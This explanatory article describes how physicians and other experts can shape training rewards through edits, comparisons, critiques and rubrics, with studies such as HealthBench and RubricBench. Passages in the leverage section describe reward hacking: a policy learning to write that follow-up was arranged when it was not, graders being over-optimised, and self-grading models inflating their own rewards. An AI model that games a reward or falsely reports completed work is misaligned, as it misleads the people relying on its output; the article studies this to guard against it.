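# How domain experts can shape training data for AI tasks that are hard to verify

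## What can an expert contribute to training?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their general knowledge by learning to predict text. Developers then train them further on particular kinds of work. The model attempts a task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that turn out well. In mathematics and much of programming, a computer program can identify the good attempts. No program can reliably do this for a legal memo, a treatment plan or an investment report, so such tasks are called hard to verify. Judging them takes a domain expert, a practitioner such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer who knows what good work in the field looks like. Experts are expensive and busy, and a training run can require far more judgements than they have time to make.

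A hospital physician can help improve a model that drafts discharge summaries, which record a patient's diagnoses, tests and treatment and give the next doctor instructions. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains that these summaries are slow to write because the facts are scattered across admission notes, ward rounds, operation notes and test results, roughly 80% of the record is free text, and the job often falls to a single clinician who did not see all of the care. The study asked resident physicians whether they would sign drafts written by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Of nine test drafts, they would sign three as written and five after minor changes, and they refused one. Nine drafts are too few to judge the model by, but the responses show that physicians usually convey their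 knowledge as a verdict and some small changes.

Hospitals that use AI to draft clinical notes accumulate clinicians' edits every day, but a model trained to reproduce those edits can learn to write down information it has not seen. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 encounters from a product that drafts clinical notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one edit with no support in the material available to the model. Such an edit may still be correct, because the doctor may have spoken to the patient or seen a lab result that never reached the model.

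Jeong and colleagues then tested this on discharge summaries. Because real edits were not publicly available, they had GPT-5.5 simulate them from summaries that clinicians had written. Training three small models on the raw edits brought their drafts closer to the clinicians' versions but made them less faithful to the patient's record. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy score, for example, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale of 1 to 5. When the researchers undid the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and largely stayed faithful to the record. The form in which a physician's knowledge enters the training therefore matters a good deal, because even a correct edit can make a bad training example.

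### How training uses a judgement

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, where each attempt is one complete run (here, one draft summary). A program, a person or another model scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to make high-reward attempts more likely.

High compared with what? In a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the comparison is with the other attempts at the same task. An attempt's reward relative to theirs is its advantage. Suppose the policy drafts four summaries for one patient, and they score 40, 55, 60 and 85 out of 100. The average is 60, so the advantages are −20, −5, 0 and +25. (GRPO usually also divides by the spread of the group, which leaves the order alone.) Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language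 Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give a simple approximation of what one training step then does:

change in an attempt's probability ≈ step size × current probability × advantage

Training makes the draft that scored 85 more likely and the draft that scored 40 less likely. It doesn't change the likelihood of the draft that scored 60, though that draft may be a decent summary.

If the physician gives every draft the same mark, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from her marks. Training also cannot reinforce what the policy never does. If no draft ever mentions the follow-up appointment, scoring drafts will not teach the policy to mention it. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction As Intelligence Part2*, describe this as a persistent problem on long specialised tasks, where successful attempts are so rare that training on outcomes alone often collapses.

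Training models directly on an expert's scores also requires many scored attempts. Ye and Benton used on the order of 100,000, with a stronger language model in place of a human expert. Scoring that many at ten minutes each would take a human expert about 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

Whether training needs an expert's input depends on the task. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) follows the usual distinction, calling a task verifiable if it has a definitive ground truth to measure against and non-verifiable if its criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. A discharge summary fits neither category well. Whether it names the right blood thinner is a question of fact, but no program can check the summary against the record well enough to answer it, and choosing what the next doctor needs to know takes clinical judgement.

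Tasks are better placed on a scale of how easily they can be verified. Sums with a known answer and code that must pass a given set of tests are at one end. The tasks that *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes as partially verifiable, where a request contains several requirements and a response may meet only some of them, are in the middle. A legal memo on an unsettled question is near the other end. A single job can have parts that are easy to verify and parts that are hard to verify. A program can run the tests on a change to a large codebase, but it cannot reliably determine whether the next engineer will be able to maintain the result. A spreadsheet can check a valuation's arithmetic, but an analyst has to judge its assumptions. Developers therefore combine different sources of reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a language model's technical report, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code,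 a second model that verifies answers in science and mathematics, and, for non-verifiable tasks, a model that compares each response with a fixed reference.

### The forms of expert input

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which gives a rough idea of how much information each form of feedback can carry. An expert who picks the better of two drafts chooses between two options and so provides at most one bit of information, while an expert who writes the summary herself chooses from all the texts she might have written. As the discharge summaries showed, more information is not always more useful, so this section discusses each form separately.

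A demonstration is the expert's own performance of the task, which the model learns to reproduce. It is the most direct way to show a model something it would never have produced, but making one takes as much work as the task itself. *DOLOMITES* (Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) collected 519 writing tasks from 266 experts in 25 fields, and a separate group of experts judged that about 61% of the tasks would take a practitioner between an hour and seven days. Many of these tasks also have several good outputs, and a demonstration shows only one, without identifying which features make it good.

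Having an expert edit a model's draft is cheaper than having the expert write from scratch. Malaviya and colleagues built the worked examples for their benchmark this way. Editing lengthened the average example from 389 to 590 words, and in a sample of 100, the experts had added facts to 88 and changed facts in 65. An edited draft still serves as a demonstration in training, so it can add knowledge that the model has no access to.

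Comparison requires much less of the expert. She reads two outputs and says which is better, without having to write anything or even be able to state her standard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists comparisons among the most common types of feedback. They can still be slow. When Jeong and colleagues had nurse practitioners compare pairs of summaries for faithfulness to the record, 90 comparisons took 30 hours, or 20 minutes each. Comparisons also give the model only an ordering, without reasons. If the winning draft was both shorter and free of a medication error, the ordering doesn't show which difference decided the choice. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) describes a related problem with training clinical models on preferences, which works for style but has limited power to keep the text factual.

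An expert can score a single output, and training can compute an advantage directly from that number. But the score hides any differences it averages over. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital without knowing which summary in each pair a physician had written. Both kinds had a median total score of 14 out of 15, but both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in only 85.3%. The AI summaries were more concise but less complete, and these differences cancelled out in the total, so a reward built from it would have treated the two kinds as equal.

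A written critique records the reasons for an expert's judgement. The expert has already read the work, so writing a few sentences about what is wrong with it probably adds little to the cost. But reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, so another model has to turn the critique into a score and serve as a proxy reward, a cheap substitute for the expert's own judgement.

Ye and Benton tested how much an expert's written feedback helps when training a model to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 acting as the expert. They trained one grading model on the expert's full written assessments and another on the scores alone. Every policy trained against the scores-only grader over-optimised within 200 steps, meaning that its reward kept rising while the expert's opinion of its stories fell. The grader trained on full assessments was much more resistant to this. A grader trained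 on the written feedback without scores did as well as one trained on both, which is encouraging for experts who would rather explain than grade. But Claude can write thousands of tidy assessments without tiring, so the result is only indirect evidence about human experts such as doctors.

An expert can write a rubric, a list of criteria that any good draft must meet, instead of commenting on each draft. A judge (a model that applies the rubric) can then use it on as many attempts as the developer likes. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) used a very small rubric. Physicians named three facts that a given patient's summary must contain, and ten models voted on whether each fact was there. On summaries from one system, the vote agreed with a panel of seven physicians at a kappa of 81%, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance. A single physician,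 compared with the other six, had a kappa of 67%. But a model could learn only what is on such a rubric, and three facts don't cover a fourth omission or whether the text is readable. Grolleau and colleagues used their checks to evaluate models and did not train on them.

Experts are also now paid to write rubrics. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes an emergency physician working through the company Mercor, whose experts write rubrics with colleagues and can earn up to hundreds of dollars an hour.

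None of these forms changes the attempt itself. But a long-horizon task has many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours or days, so an early mistake may spoil everything after it. That is a reason for the expert to step in during the attempt. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes corrections as instructive feedback because they give both the error and the remedy. Fu and colleagues built a system, APOLLO, in which two annotators watched an AI agent carry out machine-learning research in runs that could last over 30 hours. The annotators checked perhaps every ten minutes while the agent was writing a script and every six hours while a training job ran, and they sent advice only when the agent drifted.

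The researchers then trained the model GLM-4.5 on these runs, leaving out steps that failed or contradicted the advice. Its average score on 20 test tasks rose from 11.85 to 21.86. Training on runs without human advice raised it only to 12.66. Nearly half of the gap between the two results comes from five tasks on enlarging datasets, where human advice mostly kept training from lowering the score. On those tasks, the score fell from 25.49 to 6.87 after training without advice and to 23.27 after training with it.

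Finally, the expert can decide what the model practises on. Our physician might choose a patient whose medication changed twice during the stay, assemble the record, and say what a summary of that case must get right. Malaviya and colleagues had their experts describe each task (its aim, procedure, inputs and outputs, and common mistakes) as though teaching a novice. For tasks that involve software, someone must also build the environment of files, tools, programs and simulated people that the model works with.

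*UI-Mate* (2026), on models that operate graphical interfaces, explains that this takes so much work because the instruction, the starting state and the reward must all be consistent with one another. At a minimum, the reward must be 0 if the model does nothing and 1 if it reaches a known correct end state. This is a weak test, because a checker that accepts only one file name would pass it and still reject good work saved under another. Once the task is built, the developer can reuse it for every later attempt by this model or its successors.

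### Leverage

A developer with a fixed number of expert hours can compare these contributions by their leverage. Leverage is the number of training judgements that match the expert's own, divided by the hours the expert spent.

Suppose a physician marks 5,000 draft answers by hand at 10 minutes each. This takes her 833 hours, at 6 judgements an hour. If she instead spends 50 hours writing rubrics, and a judge applying them to the same answers agrees with her 85% of the time, the result is 4,250 matching judgements. That is 85 per hour of her time, about fourteen times as many.

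The figure can be misleading. If the judge marked 50,000 answers instead, leverage would rise to 850 an hour without any more work from the physician. Leverage also ignores accuracy. Grading "pass" or "fail" by coin flip would match her grades about half the time and take none of her hours, so its leverage would be infinite. Leverage is therefore only worth comparing between methods that are already accurate enough to train on.

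An agreement rate measured at the start of training is also a poor guide to the rate at the end, because training favors drafts that the judge wrongly passes. Suppose the judge passes drafts that contain the sentence "follow-up has been arranged" even when nobody arranged anything. At the start, one draft in a hundred might do this. Those drafts receive undeserved high rewards, so their advantage is positive and they become more common, and after enough steps most drafts may contain the sentence. The judge has not changed, but it no longer agrees with the physician 85% of the time, because the policy now writes the kind of drafts on which they differ.

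Ye and Benton saw something similar when they let a weak model grade with the expert's instructions. Training recovered only 8% of the achievable improvement in story writing and 39% in planning research experiments before the expert's ratings began to fall. *Soft-SVeRL* reports a related failure in which models that grade themselves become too lenient and inflate their own rewards.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues, by contrast, that this stage of training is robust to erroneous rewards, though it grants that rubrics bring "a strong dependency on the quality of the verifier". The two positions may be compatible, because random errors should tend to average out over many attempts, while an error that a policy can trigger reliably does not. The physician should therefore reserve some hours to re-mark attempts from late in training. Re-marking 60 of them would take another 10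 hours and reduce the leverage in the example from 85 to about 71. That seems worthwhile, since it would show whether the 85% still holds.

### Too little time or too little ability

So far the physician has judged every draft she read correctly, and the only problem was that there were too many to read. Ye and Benton point out that much research on supervising advanced AI deals instead with outputs that are too difficult for any human to judge. Their own methods are for cases where people could still judge any single output, but models produce them too fast for people to judge them all.

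The two problems are easy to confuse because both end with an expert approving bad work. One way to tell them apart is to imagine giving the expert one draft and as much time as she likes. If her verdict is right, she was only short of time, and it makes sense to extend her judgements to more attempts. If she would still approve a bad draft, extending her judgements only repeats the mistake. Measuring leverage won't expose the mistake, because leverage counts agreement with the expert whether or not she is right. In that case, she needs help with the checking itself. One proposal is debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a human judge.

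Real tasks do not always fit neatly into one category. A physician can check the summary of a short stay against the record. Checking the summary of a three-month stay is possible in principle, but it would take days that no hospital will give her. A lawyer may follow every step of a memo's argument and never learn that it left out the decisive precedent, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Such omissions are not rare. In the AI-written discharge summaries that Grolleau and colleagues examined, missing facts were consistently more common than contradicted ones, and a physician who has only the draft will not find what is missing.

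## How does an expert's standard become a reward?

### What tests leave out

Automatic checks work unusually well in software. An engineer can run a project's tests on a proposed change and know within minutes whether it passes. But large open-source projects do not accept a change just because it passes the tests. A maintainer, one of the engineers responsible for the project, also reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the shared code.

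METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on the same AI-written code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, took 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the human authors' tests, and it passed those tests in 38% of its attempts. The researchers then read 15 of its changes, one per task, and found none ready to merge.

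Four of the 15 changes had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed, about a third of the time a whole task had taken. But 15 changes is a small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain either project.

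METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used real maintainers and a much larger sample. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, where solutions are graded by running tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

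METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% to allow for the maintainers' own inconsistency. If they accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. They rejected some changes over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem.

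The agents had only one try, whereas a human contributor could revise after a review. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models, though the tests would still measure the same things.

If a policy writes four changes during training and all of them pass the tests, they all earn the same reward, even if a maintainer would merge only one. The policy therefore cannot learn what she wants.

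Asking her to accept or reject each change would help, but her verdict wouldn't show how close a rejected change came to being acceptable. The maintainers rated the human-written changes 90% of the way to mergeable on average but accepted only 68% of them, so many of the rejected changes must have been nearly good enough.

Breaking the verdict into parts keeps more of this information. In the 2025 study, the reviewers checked each change for five kinds of failure, and a change passed only if it had none. All 15 changes failed, so a reward based on that rule would have been zero every time. But six of the changes had three kinds of failure, six had four, and three had all five. A reward that gives credit for each kind of failure avoided could score these groups differently.

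### From criteria to a number

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational assessment and distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic judgement is one overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Atomic rubrics are the simplest to turn into a reward, because the judge only has to decide whether a draft meets each criterion, not how well.

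Suppose our physician's patient came in with an irregular heartbeat, and the hospital started him on a blood thinner and stopped his aspirin. The physician writes down three things the discharge summary should do and one serious error it might contain, and gives each a weight. The policy then writes four drafts.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Draft D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
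| Names the new blood thinner and its dose | +5 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Says who will check kidney function, and when | +4 | no | yes | no | no |
| Explains why the hospital started the drug | +2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Lists aspirin as a medicine to continue | −6 | yes | no | yes | no |
| **Points earned** | | 1 | 9 | −4 | 5 |
| **Reward** | | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.45 |

Much of the physician's expertise goes into wording the criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, recommend that a judge should be able to check each criterion without outside context or specialist knowledge. To check "Arranges appropriate follow-up", the judge would have to know what follow-up is appropriate. A better criterion is "Says that the family doctor should check kidney function within two weeks", because the physician has already made the medical decision. *ClinAlign* (2026), which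 trains medical models on physician-revised rubrics, similarly calls for observable behaviours that are easy to verify from the text.

The judge reads each draft and marks every criterion as met or not met. For the aspirin criterion, "met" means that the draft contains the error. A program then combines the marks:

reward = points earned ÷ total positive points available, or 0 if the result is negative

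Draft A names the drug and explains why the hospital started it, which earns 5 + 2 points, but it also tells the patient to continue the aspirin, which loses it 6. The positive weights add up to 11, so its reward is (5 + 2 − 6)/11 = 0.09. The denominator excludes the penalty, so a draft that earns all 11 points and avoids the error scores exactly 1. Dividing by the available points also puts rewards for patients with long and short rubrics on the same scale.

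Training then uses these rewards like any others. Only drafts B and D score above the group's average of 0.34, so the policy becomes more likely to write summaries like B and, to a lesser extent, D.

The weights also imply trade-offs that the physician may not have intended. A draft that meets all three positive criteria but lists the aspirin would score (11 − 6)/11 = 0.45, the same as draft D, which only names the drug. If she thinks no amount of good content makes up for the aspirin, she needs a penalty of at least 11, which would bring any draft with the error down to zero. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, uses a rule instead. Critical violations, such as missing emergency symptoms or inventing patient data, force a score of 1, so good work elsewhere cannot offset them.

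Flooring the reward at zero has a drawback too. Draft C earned −4 points and a blank page would earn none, but both get a reward of 0, so training cannot teach the policy that C is worse. If every draft falls below zero, the policy learns nothing from that patient. According to *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical rubrics, allows negative scores on single cases and limits only a model's average over all cases to between 0 and 1. That works for measuring a model, but a developer who uses the same rubrics for training has to decide what to do with negative scores on individual attempts.

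A wrong mark on a heavily weighted criterion can also change the order of the drafts. If the judge wrongly marks draft B as listing the aspirin, B's reward falls from 0.82 to 0.27, and D then has the highest reward in the group. The usefulness of the physician's rubric therefore depends on how reliably a model can apply it.

### HealthBench and the reliability of the judge

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, offers some of the best evidence. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a message that a model must answer. National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 26 specialties, who between them have practised in 60 countries, helped define the criteria, wrote the rubrics and checked the grading model's marks against human judgement.

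Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and together the rubrics contain more than 48,000 criteria. Hisada and colleagues explain that each criterion has a description, a weight and one of five labels: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. The weight is positive for desirable content and negative for errors and safety risks.

A set of 34 criteria, called consensus criteria, is instead reused across many conversations. *Evaluating AI Models for Healthcare with HealthBench* explains that several physicians validated each criterion, and that the set covers critical situations such as emergency referrals. Having several physicians validate a criterion costs more than having one physician write it, but that cost is spread across all the conversations that use it.

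OpenAI used the consensus criteria to test GPT-4.1, the model that served as the judge. Physicians marked whether each model response met a given criterion, and OpenAI compared their marks with GPT-4.1's. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed the physicians' 60,896 marks. The marks came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 combinations of a conversation, a response and a criterion. Usually two physicians marked each combination, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

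The judge's macro F1 score was 0.709. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" marks and one for "not met" marks. The "met" score combines the share of the judge's "met" marks that the physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' "met" marks that the judge found, and it is high only if both shares are high. The "not met" score works the same way. Simple agreement would be misleading because about 77% of the physicians' marks were "met". A judge that marked everything as met would agree with them that often, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

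Agreement between the judge and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and so did agreement among the physicians. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* found a similar result with 411 cancer-care criteria. Physicians averaged a macro F1 of 0.625 when compared with their colleagues, and the model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.601.

These results suggest that a judge can grade about as well as one additional physician. For training, that standard is lower than it sounds, because physicians disagree with one another fairly often. Several physicians who make different mistakes would also partly correct one another, while a single judge's repeated mistakes do not average out.

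The test also covered only the 34 consensus criteria, while most of the 48,000 criteria each apply to just one conversation. Those might be easier to mark, since "names the dose" leaves less room for argument than "recognises an emergency". Some evidence comes from Hisada and colleagues, who adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. For each case, two physicians who had not worked on it reviewed the criteria and marked a model's response. Both reviewers approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes, but they agreed on only 75.6% of the 911 marks that could be compared (kappa 0.51). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because approving a reasonable criterion is easier than applying it to a borderline answer. Still, physicians who accept the same written standard can often disagree about whether an answer meets it.

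A rubric also reflects where its author practises. To adapt rubrics for Japan, Hisada and colleagues had to change emergency numbers, drug names, insurance arrangements and clinical guidelines. They marked the same model responses with the adapted rubrics and with a plain translation of the originals. The ranking of 18 models stayed roughly the same, but 17.7% of the marks on modified criteria flipped, compared with 7.3% from repeating the marking. The ranking may be enough for choosing a model, but training uses the individual marks, so a model trained on the translated rubrics would lose reward for advice that is correct in Japan.

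### What followed HealthBench

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests models on questions that clinicians ask about their own work. It covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes it in a larger set of medical tests, describes 525 cases, each with its own physician-developed rubric, and a score adjusted for response length. The adjustment makes sense because answers earn points for what they include, so a longer answer has more chances to earn them. In training, the same incentive could produce summaries that are complete but too long for a busy doctor to use.

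*InclusionMed* also describes PhysicianBench, which tests agents on work inside an electronic health record rather than on conversations. Its 100 cases have 670 checkpoints. A program checks whether the agent left the record in the right state, and a rubric covers the agent's reasoning and documentation. A developer could divide a reward the same way, so that the judge marks only what a program cannot check.

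OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and that their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria. OpenAI also had physicians answer health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher. This is a company's account of its own product, but if it is right, it weakens the case for training models on answers that physicians write to such questions. A physician who would write a worse answer than the model may still be able to spot what is wrong with the model's answer, and a rubric can make use of that ability.

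### Rubrics as a training reward

HealthBench measures models, but a good measure may make a poor reward. Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested rubrics directly as a reward. They used GRPO to train the small model Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 20,000 science questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

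Each question had its own rubric. The researchers asked for 7 to 20 criteria per question, and the average was 7.5. Each criterion had one of four labels, which the researchers converted into weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall to avoid.

They combined the marks in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately, and the reward is the combined weight of the criteria met, divided by the combined weight of all the criteria. Pitfalls are worded positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns points for avoiding them and no reward can be negative. Our physician could do the same by replacing her −6 criterion with a +6 criterion, "does not list aspirin as a medicine to continue". The total weight would then be 17. Draft C would score 2/17 = 0.12 and a blank page 6/17 = 0.35, so the reward would now show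 that C is worse than writing nothing.

In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric with its labels and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The labels indicate which criteria matter most, but the exact weighting is left to the judge. This worked best overall in the experiments. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle and were hard to tune, though they are easier to interpret. With explicit aggregation, a physician who disagrees with a reward can find the criterion responsible and correct it, which she can't do from a single overall score.

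The main comparison was with a judge that gave a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Training with implicit aggregation achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

The 31% may overstate what the rubric format contributes. The researchers had models write the rubrics from reference answers, so a judge with a rubric also had information about the right answer that the other judge lacked. A smaller experiment helps to separate the two effects. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, with these results:

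| What the judge used during training | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric (implicit aggregation) | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The bottom row compares rubrics that a model wrote with and without seeing the reference answer. The rubric format added 8.1 points when neither method used a reference and 4.2 points when both did. The format itself therefore seems to help, and to help more when the judge has little other information.

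In the same experiment, a model trained to reproduce expert answers scored only 20.4%. On this test, expert answers were more useful as a standard for marking the model's attempts than as text to imitate.

These scores may overstate the improvement. HealthBench uses rubrics, so it may favour models trained with rubrics. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and marked the final test, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond is less open to these objections because its questions have fixed answers, but it is also much smaller.

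Rubrics also made small, cheap judges more useful. The researchers took answers that practitioners had approved, made deliberately worse copies, and asked judges of different sizes to score both. With a rubric, every judge was better at picking out the approved answer, and the smallest judges improved most. This fits the idea that a well-written criterion leaves the judge less to work out.

Rubrics written for each question worked better as a training reward than a fixed list with items such as "response is concise". Gunjal and colleagues explain that general criteria miss what a particular question requires and the mistakes that models commonly make on it. A general rubric from our physician could require a correct list of medicines, but the judge could not learn from it that this patient's aspirin had been stopped. Writing one general rubric for every task could still save an expert a great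 deal of time. *PatientAgentBench* uses a general rubric to evaluate assistants, so it can add new scenarios without further physician annotation.

The weights mattered less than the worked example might suggest. In another comparison on HealthBench, full rubrics led to a score of 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it slightly to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. For these rubrics, covering more of what makes an answer good helped more than ranking the criteria by importance. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls had no effect because models are poor at writing them, since anticipating the most serious mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise. Penalties written by physicians might be more useful, but this comparison did not test them.

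GPT-4o, not a physician, wrote the rubrics for the main medical experiment, using reference answers from existing datasets. A smaller run with HealthBench's physician-written rubrics scored about the same as one with model-written rubrics. The experiments therefore show that rubrics work as a reward, but not that it matters whether an expert writes them.

One of the published examples shows how much this approach depends on the reference answer. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150, to avoid correcting too quickly. The rubric makes "about 150" an essential criterion. A judge can easily check for that number, but nothing in the rubric tests whether it is the right dose. Even if a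 physician would have chosen a different dose, training would still reward the policy for recommending 150.

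## Can a model write the rubric instead?

Physicians have to spend time writing a rubric for every new patient, whereas a language model can draft one cheaply. In Gunjal and colleagues' smaller run, training a model with model-written rubrics worked about as well as training it with physicians' rubrics. But other studies have found model-written rubrics much worse than human ones.

Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Some tested whether a model's rubric resembles an expert's. Others tested whether it helps a judge choose the better of two answers, or whether training with it produces a better model. A rubric can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

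### Choosing the better answer

The strongest evidence against model-written rubrics concerns judging accuracy. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. They kept only difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer, more neatly formatted or more confident. Annotators then wrote a rubric for each task from the request alone, without seeing the answers. Judges chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human one. Four of the seven judge models scored as follows:

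| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges were more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. Zhang and colleagues give the difference as 27%, meaning percentage points. It ranged from 22.1 to 28.3 points across the judges and averaged about 26, so the human rubrics raised accuracy by nearly half in relative terms.

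The rubrics were mainly at fault, not the judges. When two people judged 100 of the pairs, they were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with Gemini's.

In two of the published examples, the model wrote criteria for the request as worded and missed a problem with the request that the human rubric writer noticed. In one, a user wants Java code that converts database queries from one language to another and handles "all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human rubric required an answer to admit this and state which cases it covered. The model's rubric required particular programming tools and treated "all the cases" as achievable, so the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to be complete. In the other, a user wants to know what 120,000 in savings will be worth after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask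 for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic and so favoured an answer that assumed 3%.

Using more computation on the rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria chosen at random from each human rubric, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

These results probably exaggerate the gap on ordinary work, because the researchers chose pairs that mislead judges. Without a rubric, several judges did worse than a coin flip. The size of the gap may also be different in medicine or law, because the nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students experienced in evaluating language models, and the tasks were mostly conversation, coding and science.

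### Resembling an expert's rubric

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated rubrics with the human ones. Five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion. Some of the unmatched criteria may still have been reasonable.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) found a similar problem in medicine. Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics for HealthBench conversations, and another model rated how closely they matched the physicians' rubrics. The rubrics Qwen wrote without examples scored 0.52 out of 1.

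In one of these conversations, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' 14 criteria include specific advice, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first and massaging the uterus if there is heavy bleeding after the birth. They also deduct points for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour could not perform on herself. The model's ten criteria are sensible but general, such as recommending transfer to a better-equipped hospital and listing warning signs.

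The model's rubric also contains a serious scoring error. Five of its criteria describe good behaviour but carry negative points, such as −5 for "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". The positive points add up to 17 and the negative ones to −17, so an answer that does everything right scores 0. An answer that meets the criteria with positive points but also gives all the dangerous advice gets full marks. A physician who read the rubric could correct this quickly, but if nobody did, the error would reward the wrong answers in training.

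Dhole's remedy is to find 20 similar conversations and show the model the rubrics physicians wrote for them. This raised the similarity score to 0.57, and the model missed 41% of the physicians' criteria instead of 56%. It also produced more near-duplicate criteria, which can give one quality too much weight.

A model can learn to write rubrics that look more like physicians' rubrics but score answers less like them. Dhole scored physician-written answers with both the model's and the physicians' rubrics and measured the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Showing the model similar rubrics raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.55. Training the model to write rubrics, with a reward based mostly on similarity, increased similarity from 0.52 to 0.55 but lowered the correlation to 0.33.

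A model's rubric can also be too easy to satisfy. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, switching from human-curated to AI-generated rubrics raised the average score of 22 models by 17.9 points, and the best model reached 95.2%. But 18 of the models moved by at most one place in the ranking, so such rubrics may be good enough for choosing a model. They are less suitable for training, because most attempts would score close to the maximum and get nearly the same reward.

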